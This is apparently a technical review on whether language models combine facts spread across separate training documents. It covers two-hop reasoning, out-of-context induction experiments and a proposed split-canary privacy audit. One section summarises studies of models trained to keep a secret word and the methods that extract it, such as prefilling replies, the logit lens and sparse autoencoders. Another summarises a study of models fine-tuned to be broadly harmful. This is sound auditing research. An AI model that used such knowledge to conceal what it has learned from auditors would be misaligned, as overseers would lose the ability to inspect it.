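This replacement raised accuracy on a sentence-completion version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55% for ordinary fine-tuning and the other existing methods that Shi tried, so the model had not lost the ability to find a country's language. It also helped in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, though less. As a control, Shi inserted the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated entity, and accuracy never exceeded 20%, so the benefit came from inserting the right entity rather than from disturbing the model.

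In a related experiment on the unedited models, inserting the bridge in the early or middle layers improved the answers, but inserting it in the late layers did not, presumably because the model had already started retrieving the second fact. Shi also measured whether the hidden state for the bridge was closer to the new entity or the old one. At the layer where Qwen2.5-7B finishes using the bridge, it was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after fine-tuning. Although the fine-tuned model had learned to say "Latvia", it often still represented the country as Russia during the two-hop question.

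Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss:

> additional loss = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here e is the original model's hidden state for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence, and h is the hidden state of the model in training at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The term is zero when the two are identical, so training pulls the hidden state for the bridge's description towards the original model's representation of Latvia. Another term keeps the representations for a few other people unchanged, so that the model does not learn to treat everyone as Latvian.

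This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 213 questions from 30% to 71%, without any two-hop examples in the training data. The model scored 54% with its original facts. These figures use lenient scoring, which accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output and gives the model two versions of each question. Under a stricter rule, accuracy rose from 15% to 50%, compared with 35% for the original facts. On the half-invented pairs from Balesni and colleagues, the method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%.

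It also explains why one of the earlier repairs failed. Balesni and colleagues had tried to make the model's internal state resemble the bridge's name, either as a word to output or as a word in the input. Shi retested both targets and found little or no improvement. Neither target matches the representation the model forms in its middle layers after processing the name in a sentence.

However, every bridge in the main experiments was an entity the model already knew. Shi's method needs the original model's representation of Latvia as its target, which is useful because the model already associates Latvia with a language, a capital and so on. A model that has never encountered Tarn Optics has no such representation to copy. The results therefore don't show that the method would work for a canary in which both facts and the bridge are new.

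### Where the two accounts conflict

A person does not always have to appear in combined text during pretraining for a model to chain facts about them. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen did not exist before fine-tuning, yet Llama could sometimes chain facts about her and other invented people, and did so much more often with Shi's method. Karmim and colleagues tested small models trained only on synthetic text. Their result may hold for those models but not for a large model trained on much of the web.

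A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. In all of Shi's main experiments, the second fact was about a real entity and came from pretraining. If practice matters mainly for the second fact, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found, a model should be able to use a new first fact as long as it represents the bridge properly. This fits the results from the half-invented pairs and the patching experiments. It also fits the failure with two invented facts, since the second fact in those pairs was as new as the first.

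The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether examples of combined facts help, though the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, these examples raised accuracy for the first group from 8% to as much as 83%. Shi tested CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, and it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the 213 questions (27% against 30% in Qwen2.5-7B). Its improvements were on other questions, whose answers had already appeared in the training text. If the first group's high score came partly from answers in the combined text, then in both experiments such text helped the model with the combinations it covered and did little for others.

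Karmim and colleagues attribute the failure to missing experience in pretraining, while Shi attributes it to how the model stores the new fact. One way to compare these explanations, which neither paper tries, would be to apply Shi's additional loss to people in the second group, whose facts the model knows but has never combined. If the model could then answer the two-hop questions, missing experience would not be the main obstacle. If it still failed, this would support the view that the upper layers need practice with the second fact.

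Both accounts predict what Balesni and colleagues observed for two invented facts in separate documents, because the model has no practice in using the second fact and no established representation of the bridge. An auditor who plants such a pair during ordinary fine-tuning should therefore expect the model's immediate answers to be near chance accuracy. Such a result would be weak evidence that the model cannot combine information from separate documents in general, because the same model might well do so if it already knew the bridge or could write out its reasoning.

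### Larger and newer models

In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy for the second group was 1% at all three model sizes: 124, 354 and 774 million weights. Shi found a modest improvement with larger models. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 reached 30% accuracy with 7 billion weights and 38% with 14 billion. With the additional loss, the larger model reached 78%.

The increase is much clearer in commercial models that answer questions about real facts. In one demanding set, a question might ask who won a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Their scores fell to 3.9%, 7% and 34% on three-hop questions, and all the models were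 at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Adding filler text after the question (the numbers from 1 to 300) raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it responds, so a test without them can underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning.

It can also be hard to ensure that a commercial model is not reasoning in writing. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the tester had to start its reply for it and reject any response that contained reasoning. There is still a small chance that some reasoning was hidden, which would make the 60% too high. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a broader set of 43 benchmarks, using a separate prompt for each and restricting the output format to prevent written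 reasoning.

According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. On a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra did well on some and failed others.

Such results are evidence against the idea that transformers cannot chain remembered facts in a single pass, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can chain facts it learned from two particular documents. The training data may include a web page that combines the facts, so some researchers exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Even if no page combines them, a famous person or chemical element appears in thousands of documents, while a planted fact may appear in only a few dozen.

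GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most capable model that Balesni and colleagues tested with two invented facts, and it performed at chance level. Models have since become much better at giving immediate answers about real facts, so this result is a poor guide to what current models would do. Repeating the experiment on them would show whether the improvement extends to newly learned facts or whether models still need to know the bridge beforehand.

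## Inferring an unstated fact from many documents

GPT-3.5 could often identify a hidden city after training on the city's distances from other places, even though GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model, failed to connect two invented facts without written reasoning. The city experiment comes from *Connecting the Dots*, which introduced the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning" in 2024. The paper's models are now obsolete, but later studies have reused its tasks, and its main baseline is still a good way to check that a model inferred a fact rather than guessed it.

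### A city known only by its distances

Every task in the study begins with a latent value, z, a fact that the training documents imply but never state. One procedure, φ_T, uses z to generate the training documents, and another, φ_E, uses it to generate the test questions:

> d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)
>
> Q ~ φ_E(z)

Here ~ means "drawn at random from". The questions take a different form from the documents, and the model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The test prompt contains none of the documents.

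In the city task, Treutlein and colleagues gave random five-digit codes to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Here, z might be the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. A typical training example was a question about the distance between City 50337 and Sydney, with the answer 16,900 km. London is almost exactly as far from Sydney, so this example alone isn't enough to identify the city. Other examples were about compass directions, such as whether City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

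The researchers compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby one would have made the task trivial. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the model could not match it to a figure memorized in pretraining, and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. With five wordings of every question, this produced 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per hidden city. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own codes, wordings and known cities. Every prompt explained that the codes stood for real cities, so the models only had to work out which city each code meant.

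For new cities at least 2,000 km away, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. The models correctly named the city a code stood for 56% of the time. The researchers also asked them to pick a common food in the hidden city, with four wrong answers drawn from nearby countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. If the city was in France, for example, a model had to connect the code to France and then France to a French dish.

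The hidden city's fame made a large difference. When the city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities. The five cities are far apart, so a model that had learned only the rough region could often have answered correctly by naming a famous city there. This is a possible, less impressive explanation of the 56%. The food question is harder to explain this way, because its wrong answers came from the same region.

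### The shuffled-name baseline

To show that a model has inferred a fact, a researcher needs to know how often it would give the right answer without inferring it. The same model before fine-tuning is a weak baseline. Its training data never mentioned "City 50337", so it usually refuses to answer, and almost any fine-tuned model would score better.

Suppose fine-tuning taught a model only to answer with a city, and it always answers "Paris". It is right for one code in five, so it scores 20%. The untrained model refuses to answer and scores zero. The comparison would show a 20-point gain, even though the fine-tuned model cannot tell one code from another.

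The shuffled-name baseline avoids this error by using the fine-tuned model itself. The researchers kept the correct answer fixed but asked about randomly chosen codes:

> score = average over cities c of Pr(model answers c, when asked about c's own code)
>
> baseline = average over cities c and codes k of Pr(model answers c, when asked about k)

The model that always answers "Paris" scores 20% on both measures, so its gain is zero. A model that has learned every code scores 100% against a baseline of 20%. A model can beat the baseline only if its answers depend correctly on the code.

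If a model always gives one of the valid answers, the baseline equals random guessing, which is 1 in 5 for the cities and 1 in 19 in a similar task with functions. If it sometimes gives irrelevant answers, the baseline is lower and easier to beat. For multiple-choice questions about the cities, where refusal is not a problem, the researchers did use the untrained model as the baseline. Their main worry there was that a model might favor the right option because it stands out, as Paris does in a list with Toulouse and Nice, and the untrained model would share that preference.

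The baseline controls for a general preference for certain answers, but scoring above it doesn't show whether a model has learned the hidden value fully or only in part. A model that had learned only the region of each city would also score above it.

### What one coin flip is worth

With coins, it is possible to calculate how much evidence each document contains. The following example is an illustration, not one of the study's experiments. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, both equally likely, and each document reports one flip. If the true value is 0.7, a flip of heads multiplies the odds in favor of the truth by 7/3, which is 1.22 bits of evidence. Tails counts against the truth by the same amount. The average is

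> 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.49 bits per flip

A reader with one document can therefore reach odds of only 7 to 3. Twenty independent flips give about 9.8 bits of evidence on average. If 14 of the 20 are heads, the expected number, the odds are about 880 to 1. About 2% of the time, more than half of the flips would be tails, and the evidence would favor the wrong value.

The coin task in *Connecting the Dots* was much harder. Its hardest question was whether a biased coin landed on its more likely side with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and one flip gives only about 0.04 bits of information about that. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time. They trained each model on four coins, two of them fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails, with 1,500 single-flip examples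 per coin. The probability was 0.7 for the biased coins in half the models and 0.8 in the other half.

Every model preferred the answer 0.8, including those trained on 0.7, so a test of only the 0.8 models would have looked like a success. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the size of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by training value. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could also say whether a coin was biased toward heads or tails, but only GPT-4 could reliably tell a biased coin from a fair one.

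The models had also learned exaggerated biases. When they predicted flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in the training data, they gave heads a probability above 90%. The researchers don't know why. An auditor testing whether a model can infer a probability should therefore also check what probability it learned to predict.

### Functions, and values without names

For another task, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 19 simple arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. About half of the 96,000 examples gave only a function's output for one input. When asked to define a function in Python, the models succeeded with most of the simpler ones and struggled with more complicated ones, such as −5x + 3. They could also work out an input from its output, although the examples had always put the input first.

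A further set of models could define unusual functions such as x + 883, so success did not depend on having seen a particular function often in pretraining. Success was erratic, though. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, instead answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3.

The models were also weak at combining two hidden functions, even though they had trained on such combinations for eight of the other functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two results. These questions are the closest in the study to chaining two newly learned facts.

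A code or function name gives the model something to attach the inferred value to, but real documents may not contain such a name. The researchers therefore ran a version without names, in which every training document used one of two hidden functions. The models picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, but their accuracy was poor.

Of the tasks, the parity task most strictly requires a model to combine documents. Each hidden variable is 0 or 1, and each document reveals only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. If both values are equally likely beforehand, one document reveals nothing about any single variable. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the open model Llama 3 produced similar results.

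### Prompts and larger models

GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the city, coin and parity tasks when the documents were in its prompt instead of its training data and it answered without writing out its reasoning. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 hardly helped. GPT-4o did better on the city questions, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used thousands of relevant documents in most tasks, and the researchers chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. The comparison still supports the view that the models made the inference during training, but it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do if it could reason in writing about the documents in its prompt.

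GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. In the city task, it also predicted the training data better, with an error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. In the other three, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but still answered more questions about the hidden values correctly. So its advantage did not come only from learning the documents more accurately. It is unclear whether model size explains the advantage, because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

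### Recognizing a chatbot by its habits

Induction means inferring a rule from many observations, while abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can perform abduction with explanations it learned in training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies appeared to be in German, and asked for its name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time.

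GPT-4o had answered "Pangolin" 49% of the time with no conversation to go on, so the German replies raised that rate by only about 35 percentage points. It failed with the other two chatbots and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. In the successful Pangolin test, the model had to combine one fact from training with evidence in the prompt, which is not quite cross-document integration.

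In a follow-up experiment, Imran and colleagues supplied the evidence through training as well. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had already learned the descriptions of the chatbots reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while a model that had not learned them needed all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often during the first five rounds than before the fine-tuning began. This tendency later disappeared, possibly because the model was forgetting its earlier training.

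The researchers suggest two mechanisms. The model may reason in two steps, first inferring a habit from the replies and then a name from the habit. Or training may have associated the word "Pangolin" with German, so that German text makes the model more likely to produce the name. They point out that only two-step reasoning would let a model answer a question such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies.

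### Secret words and how to get them out

A model may infer a fact but fail to state it when asked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately built models with this problem in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They based the models on Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They trained each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on conversations full of hints about one secret word, such as "smile". The word itself never appeared in the conversations. The models learned to give good hints without revealing the word.

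The researchers tried several ways to recover the words, with ten attempts per model:

| Method | Success rate across models |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% |
| Trick prompts written by another language model | 17.5% |
| Start the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Show the model's hints to another language model | 95% |
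| Logit lens, best guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, five best guesses | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five best guesses | 55% |

The methods in the last four rows require access to the model's internal activity. The logit lens converts activity in a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word, which can reveal a word that later layers suppress. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. An auditor who had only prompted the models for the word would have concluded that they hadn't learned it.

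Taboo models are good evidence that a model can learn a word it has never seen in its fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence that it can combine documents. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a follow-up with similar models, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used an automatic check to ensure that the hints in the training conversations were sufficient to identify the word. If a single conversation is enough to identify the word, the model doesn't need to combine several. The same objection applies to another model in the follow-up, which learned the user's gender from answers that consistently suited a man or a woman.

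The follow-up also shows that a narrow training set can easily make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, the training data contained only material related to the secret. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective on Taboo. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated chat examples. The models still learned their secrets, but nearly every method, internal or not, now had little success when the auditor asked the Taboo models directly. Writing the start of the model's reply still revealed the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

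The form of a question can affect what a model reveals, even when the model was not trained to keep secrets. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five banned ingredients and found that the model could not list them on request. Yet its reports about individual ingredients were 87.8% accurate, compared with 77.4% for predictions from each ingredient's base rate. Newer tools are meant to make such knowledge easier to obtain. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. It detected all seven implanted behaviors, while the closest earlier tool missed some and reported wrong ones instead.

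### Newer models and mixed data

Evidence from stronger models mostly concerns what they infer about themselves. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did, even though the prompt contained no examples of their behavior. The harmful versions seem to have inferred a general description of themselves from many training examples. But a harmful model might give alarming answers about any topic, including itself, so the ratings alone do not establish that it made an inference.

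*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) repeats the city and function tasks on versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to generalize from the fine-tuning data repeatedly appeared and disappeared between these versions. The researchers conjecture that the internal representations this ability depends on can suddenly break and later recover. A failure in one version is therefore weak evidence about whether the next will fail.

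Treutlein and colleagues warned that inference might be harder in realistic training data, where the relevant documents are scattered among many irrelevant ones. The best evidence on this concerns grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated how much every training sentence had contributed to the model's preference for the correct version. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

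They then deleted those 60,000 sentences and trained new models from scratch. For every pattern, accuracy fell more than it did when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences selected for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the selected sentences were not just generally useful.

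This shows that models learn from scattered indirect evidence in ordinary text, but not that indirect evidence is enough, because sentences with the pattern itself stayed in the training data. A grammatical pattern also recurs throughout a language, whereas the evidence for a hidden fact about one person may appear in only a few dozen documents.

### Why induction can work where chaining fails

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several of these tasks and then examined its internal activity. Much of what the model had learned amounted to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to that activity. They then trained such vectors directly and added them only where a city's code or a function's name appeared. With no other change, the model could answer questions about the hidden city or function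 at least as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a single vector can recover fine-tuned behavior.

Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy hypothesis" is that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, along with everything it knows about the city, and fine-tuning only has to steer the code towards it. But the vectors that worked looked little like the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. When the researchers trained added weights in every layer, the model inferred almost nothing about the cities or functions, but training a single well-chosen layer worked.

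The hypothesis may explain why induction can succeed where two-hop questions about invented facts fail, though this part is conjecture. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps a model predict all 5,045 training examples about that city, so training reinforces the inference even though no document states it. But a model can predict "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" perfectly without connecting Russ to Showing, and making the connection would not improve either prediction.

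Once the model treats the code like the name Paris, it can also use what it already knows about France and French food, much as models did better on two-hop questions when they had learned the second fact in pretraining. This would explain why models did well on the food question but badly at combining two newly learned functions. The parity results are harder to explain, because a single parity document does not favor either value of a variable. It's unclear how training on one document at a time would begin to move the model towards the right answer.

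To test the conjecture, one could replace Paris with an invented town, generate distances from its made-up coordinates, and ask the model which country the town is in or which capital is nearest. The distances would be just as informative, but the model would have no existing representation of the town to steer towards. If the model did as well as it does with Paris, the conjecture would be wrong or at least incomplete.

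## Building a canary whose secret is split across documents

Privacy auditors plant random secrets in training data, and two-hop experiments have spread linked facts across separate documents. The design below combines the two techniques. It is a proposal rather than a published method, though most of its parts come from published work.

### The courier example

An auditor invents 100 people and 100 delivery companies, or couriers. After matching each person to one courier at random, the auditor draws a random four-digit code for each courier. Two documents then hold the halves of each split canary:

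> Document 1: "Ilse Varga sends all her parcels with Oskel Freight."
> Document 2: "The gate code at Oskel Freight is 6038."

The test question is "What is the gate code of Ilse Varga's courier?" The bridge entity is Oskel Freight, and the secret is 6038. The auditor ranks the secret among all 10,000 four-digit codes. Neither document alone is enough to answer the question, because the first contains no code and the second contains nothing about Varga.

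However, the second halves together list the only 100 codes that any of these people could have. A model that learned this list, but not who uses which courier, could narrow Varga's code from 10,000 possibilities to 100, a gain of 6.64 bits. The other 6.64 bits depend on knowing her courier. An exposure of 7 bits is therefore no evidence of chaining here, though it would be good evidence that a model had memorized an ordinary canary.

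### A sum and a pool of weak clues

A second construction removes this leak. Each person has two random codes, and the secret is their sum, added digit by digit without carrying:

> Document 1: "Ilse Varga's amber code is 2746."
> Document 2: "Ilse Varga's blue code is 6815."
>
> secret digit = (amber digit + blue digit) mod 10, which gives 8551

Here "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. Someone who knows only the amber code knows nothing about the sum, because each of the 10,000 possible sums corresponds to exactly one blue code, and all blue codes are equally likely. There is also no bridge entity, because both documents name Varga. The model can look up each code separately instead of using one answer to find the next.

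A high score would be strong evidence of integration, but a low one might only show that the model is bad at arithmetic. Balesni and colleagues cite research in which transformers got worse at multi-digit addition as the problems got harder. Testing the model with both codes in the prompt would show whether arithmetic is the problem. One-digit codes would make the arithmetic easier, but they would also cap exposure at 3.32 bits, so the audit would need more people. The question also has to explain the sum, because nothing in the training data prompts the model to calculate it beforehand. This construction therefore tests whether a model can combine facts when asked, and is unlikely to detect combination during training.

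The third construction is a pooled canary, adapted from the hidden-city task in *Connecting the Dots*. The auditor matches each person at random to one of 100 well-known cities, where all of that person's parcels originate. No document names the city. Instead, each one reports a driver's guess, such as "The driver reckoned that Ilse Varga's parcels start out somewhere north of Madrid." The guesses are independent and right 70% of the time, so each reduces the uncertainty by at most

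> 1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

on average. (This is a different quantity from the 0.49 bits of evidence per coin flip in the earlier example, although the odds are the same.) Identifying one city out of 100 takes 6.64 bits, so even an ideal reader would need at least 56 documents. In practice it would take more, because many comparisons are nearly useless. Most large cities are south of Oslo, for instance.

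The original task's distances would be too informative for this purpose. A distance accurate to within 200 km confines the city to a band covering at most about 3% of the earth's surface, so a few documents would nearly identify it. The auditor should also take the reference cities, such as Madrid, from a list separate from the candidates. Otherwise, the guesses about Varga might eventually mention every candidate except the right one, which would reveal the answer.

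| Construction | Documents needed | Highest exposure | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 13.29 bits | The model used one planted fact to look up another |
| Sum | 2 | 13.29 bits | The model recalled two planted facts and calculated with them |
| Pool | At least 56 | 6.64 bits | The model weighed many clues that were nearly worthless individually |

The chain is the closest of these to a realistic leak, and the rest of the design uses it as the example.

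### Five arms in one training run

Before planting anything, the auditor draws all the names, matches and codes. The next step is to assign the 100 people at random to five groups of twenty, called arms, along with their couriers:

| Arm | What the auditor plants | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Halves apart | Both halves, in separate documents | Testing for integration |
| Halves together | Both halves, in the same document | Checking that the audit can detect a code the model has learned |
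| First half only | The person's courier | Detecting leaks from names or wording |
| Second half only | The courier's code | Measuring any preference for codes in the training data |
| Nothing | Neither half | Measuring what the model gains from the training in general |

The random assignment follows *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), in which a fair coin toss decides whether each canary goes into the training data. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the same procedure. Tossing one coin for each half of a split canary would produce every arm except "halves together". The published method also converts its results into a bound on the privacy loss, but that bound doesn't apply directly here, because each secret depends on two records.

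The "second half only" arm matters most for interpreting the result. Three of the arms include the courier's code, so the training data contains 60 codes. If the model learns to assign these codes higher probability than all others, but not to link each code to the right person, the people in the "halves apart" arm would have a median exposure of about 8.4 bits, while those in the "nothing" arm would stay near 1 bit. The "second half only" arm would also have a median of about 8.4 bits, which would show that this gap isn't evidence of integration.

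In the "first half only" arm, the code is nowhere in the training data. If accuracy for these people is above chance, the planting has gone wrong. For example, the language model that wrote the documents may have included a code it was supposed to leave out.

An arm with nothing planted is worth including even when the codes are random, as Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) show in *FICTIONALQA*. They used GPT-4o to write 1,500 documents about 100 invented events, in five styles such as news reports and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote 7,500 questions, of which 3,036 remained after they removed duplicates and any that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

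The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text. Its accuracy on four-option questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. But its accuracy rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about the other events, which it had never seen. A comparison model trained only on web text showed no such improvement. So an auditor who compared the model with its earlier self, or with a separate model trained without the invented documents, would have wrongly credited almost the whole gain to learned facts.

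Some of the gain came from a flaw in the questions. About a third of them included the same odd wrong option, "Western and Eastern", which the model often chose at first. In both groups, more than a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had stopped choosing that option. Random codes ranked against every alternative don't have this flaw. But planted documents can teach a model other things that raise its score, such as what kind of answer to expect.

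The "halves together" arm is a positive control. If the model can't give the code for these people, its failure in the "halves apart" arm is only weak evidence that it can't combine documents. Each document in this arm should name the person first, then the courier, then the code, so that the model doesn't have to reverse an association. But success in this arm would not be evidence of chaining.

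The positive control could also distort the other arms. Besides the usual interference between canaries, it gives the model twenty examples of people connected to codes, which might teach it to make such connections. Balesni and colleagues included examples of combined facts because they were testing whether a model can learn to combine them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model combines facts without such practice should repeat the run without the positive control.

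Twenty people per arm is enough to explain the design but not to detect a weak effect. A model that answers 10% of two-hop questions correctly would still get all twenty wrong about one time in eight. Balesni and colleagues tested 243 sets of facts, and a real audit should use at least that many in its main arm.

### Writing and repeating the halves

Next, the auditor has to get the model to learn the fact in each half, not just memorize the sentence that states it. Three collections of invented facts offer guidance.

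The first is Fictional Knowledge, a set of 120 passages that Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted into the training of OLMo, an open model. Bordt and Pawelczyk also used it in their shared pretraining run. Each passage describes something invented, such as a future government of Mars, and comes with 15 incomplete sentences that test three depths of learning:

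- **Memorization.** Five sentences come word for word from the passage.
- **Semantic generalization.** Five reword those sentences.
- **Compositional generalization.** Five are meant to require combining several sentences from the passage.

Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct endings at every training step. This probability jumped after each insertion and then gradually fell. The jump was largest for memorization and smallest for composition, but the gains in composition usually faded most slowly. When the researchers inserted a new paraphrase each time instead of repeating the same text ten times, the gap between memorization and semantic generalization almost disappeared. Exact copies produced larger gains at first, but the model forgot them faster, and both methods ended at a similar level.

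The composition results are weak evidence that models combine documents, because all the relevant sentences are in the same passage and some of the tests seem to need only one of them. For example, one test is to complete a sentence about where on Jupiter's moons the Martian government set up embassies, and the passage states that they were on Ganymede and Callisto. A split canary avoids both problems because no single document connects Varga to 6038.

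In FictionalQA, researchers also trained models on the structured lists of people, places and events from which GPT-4o had written the documents. The models soon memorized the lists almost perfectly, but their answers improved less than when they were trained on the varied documents. An auditor should therefore write the halves as ordinary prose in many styles, not as rows of a directory. The language model that writes them should receive only one half at a time, so that it can't reveal the other. A text search can then confirm that no document outside the positive control contains both a person's name and their courier's code.

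The third and largest collection comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. It has 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 documents per language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies, with an average length of about 20 tokens. A pooled canary would need roughly as many documents, but each would have to contain much weaker evidence than these, which "state or imply" the fact and in many cases give it away completely.

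Gaber and colleagues tested whether a fact learned in one language helps a model answer questions in another. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and planted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, with one group for each combination. The same grid would suit a split canary, with the two halves in place of the two languages. The six groups with copies of only one half would serve as the single-half arms, and the group with no copies of either as the "nothing" arm. The other nine groups would show how many copies of each half a model needs, and the auditor would only have to add the positive control. It would be better to plant exact numbers of copies, because Gaber and colleagues inserted documents at random, and facts with a target of 20 copies typically received about five more or fewer.

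Their results also affect how an auditor should write the halves. In a small model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion weights, it was worth 5.9%. The researchers then trained a model on two copies of English that used the same words but separate tokens, and nothing measurable carried over from one copy to the other. When the matching tokens shared half their internal representation, the figure rose to 82.7%.

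So a model may fail to combine two facts simply because it receives the same name as different tokens. The auditor should write "Oskel Freight" identically in both halves, with the same script and capitalization. This advice extrapolates from these experiments, which separated whole languages rather than single names, but the precaution takes no extra work.

Finally, the copies should not be too far apart. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a model never learns a fact if it loses what it gained from each appearance before the next one. They also found that smaller batches made models forget faster, especially in the composition tests. The auditor should spread both halves evenly over the same part of the run, so that the model has not forgotten one half while it still remembers the other. Gaber and colleagues trained their smaller model in 24 GPU-hours, compared with at least 12,000 for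 the larger one, so testing the planting method on a small model would take much less compute. A small model would be less useful for testing integration, because it may fail where a larger one would succeed.

### Keeping the halves out of the same sequence

A model may process the two halves together even if they are in separate documents. *SkyLadder* (2025) explains that developers pack documents of different lengths into sequences of a fixed length, with a marker at the end of each document. The attention mask determines which earlier tokens the model can use when it predicts the next one. An ordinary causal mask lets the model use everything earlier in the sequence, including unrelated documents, while an intra-document mask limits it to the current document.

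If Varga's document comes before Oskel Freight's in the same sequence, and the developer uses a causal mask, her name is in the model's context while it learns the code. This effectively moves her canary from the "halves apart" arm to the positive control.

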